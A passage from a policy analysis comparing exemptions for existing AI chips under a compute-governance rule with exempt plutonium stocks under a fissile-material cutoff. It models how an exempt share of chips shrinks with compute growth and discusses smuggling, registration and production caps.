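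An unknown starting stock could also hide new acquisitions, much as an exempt weapon reserve could hide new plutonium. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If the rule exempted old chips from registration, an owner could claim that recently smuggled ones had arrived years ago. That claim would work only for models on sale before the rule.

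States that are behind may refuse to join, or may delay until they have caught up. Delay would matter far more for chips than for plutonium. The four states still making weapon plutonium add about 0.04% to the world's stock each year, so ten more years of deadlock would hardly change the amount a cutoff exempted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a year of talks could triple the amount a chip rule exempted. Companies would also have an incentive to buy as many chips as they could before the deadline.

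### Where it breaks down

Chips wear out or become too expensive to run compared with newer ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts their working life at several years, though the exact figure is disputed. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.01% of it would decay in four years.

Companies own most AI chips. Five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A government can order a company to report its chips, but nobody can order Russia to declare its plutonium. The Constitution would require the US government to pay compensation if it seized the chips, but the government could require companies to register them without seizing them.

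Private ownership creates other problems. Companies can lobby against a rule, and Rehman assumes that they are the reason the Chip Security Act's deadlines grew longer. An exemption would also give firms that already owned many chips an advantage over new competitors, so those firms might support a production cap for commercial reasons. But no company has the veto that each member of the Conference on Disarmament has.

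Records are the other big difference. Many chips have serial numbers, and manufacturers and distributors record who bought them. Inspectors could compare those records with an owner's declaration. Chips are also separate items, so a careful count should not leave the unexplained losses that occur at plutonium plants when material sticks in pipes.

Public estimates of chip stocks are no better than those of fissile material, though. Epoch AI says most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, while the estimate of Russia's weapon HEU could be off by only 18%. Chips have the advantage that inspectors with access to company records could narrow the range a great deal, but smuggled chips would still be hard to count.

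Working chips are also easier to find than plutonium in a vault. One H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s. Small clusters would be much harder to find, and chips switched off and stored in a warehouse could not be detected by their power use.

### How quickly exempt chips become a small share

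Suppose a rule exempts every chip installed today and production continues freely. If total computing power doubles every T months, the exempt chips' share of the total after t months is:

share = 2^(−t/T)

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a doubling time of seven months. This matches the growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Epoch AI reports. After two years, the share would be:

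2^(−24/7) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

Growth may be slowing. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter, rather than the total, was doubling every nine months. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, so nine months is a reasonable slower case. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the world's 140 tonnes of weapon plutonium, assuming that states continue to add 55 kg a year.

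| Years after the rule | Exempt chips, 7-month doubling | Exempt chips, 9-month doubling | Exempt plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 99.96% |
| 2 | 9% | 16% | 99.92% |
| 3 | 3% | 6% | 99.88% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 99.84% |

The exempt chips' share falls because the total stock grows. The formula assumes that every exempt chip still works after four years, so their real share would be smaller if some were retired. Exempt plutonium, by contrast, would remain nearly the whole stock even if states kept producing more at the present rate.

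The result depends on growth continuing. If the total doubled only every two years, exempt chips would still make up a quarter of it after four years.

### When a small share still matters

Exempt chips can remain dangerous even as their share of total computing power falls. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would equal only 5% of those shipments. By Scher and colleagues' calculations, such a cluster could still perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for their training ban, in under three hours.

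Better software makes this problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, the same training would need 1/81 of the computation. An old chip would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power, but it could do more toward training a model of that ability. This is partly why their draft also restricts research.

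The harm from exempting existing chips therefore depends largely on the rule's aim. If a government wants to keep a rival from catching up, the exempt chips' share of the total matters more than their number, and exempting them does little lasting harm. If it wants to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of system, the number matters more. Fissile material is closer to the second case, because 4 kg of plutonium can be enough for a warhead no matter how much other states have.

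Built-in limits raise a similar problem. Suppose all new chips were designed so that they could not be used for very large training runs. After four years the exempt chips might provide 1% of the world's computing power, but they would be the only chips that could still do the banned training. Anyone who wanted to do it would have good reason to buy them and keep them running.

### If production stops

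The formula also assumes that factories continue to make new chips. If a rule stopped production altogether, nothing would dilute the exempt chips:

share = exempt chips ÷ (exempt chips + new chips) = exempt chips ÷ (exempt chips + 0) = 100%

The share would stay at 100% as long as any chips worked, regardless of the earlier doubling time. A partial cap would lead to a share in between. If states limited annual production to a tenth of the existing stock, exempt chips would still provide about 71% of computing power after four years (1 ÷ 1.4), assuming none wore out.

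A complete halt to AI chip production would be much closer to a cutoff-only treaty than any of the American bills are. The holders of existing chips would keep their lead, and exempting those chips would leave all of the world's AI computing power outside the rule. Unlike a plutonium cutoff, which would not remove most of the existing stock on any useful timescale, a long enough halt would do so as chips failed. But owners would probably repair their chips and run them for longer than they do now, and they could finish a large training run long before the chips wore out.

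A government that might later want to cap production should therefore register existing chips first. Registration does not require new hardware, and owners have less reason to hide chips while they can still easily buy more.
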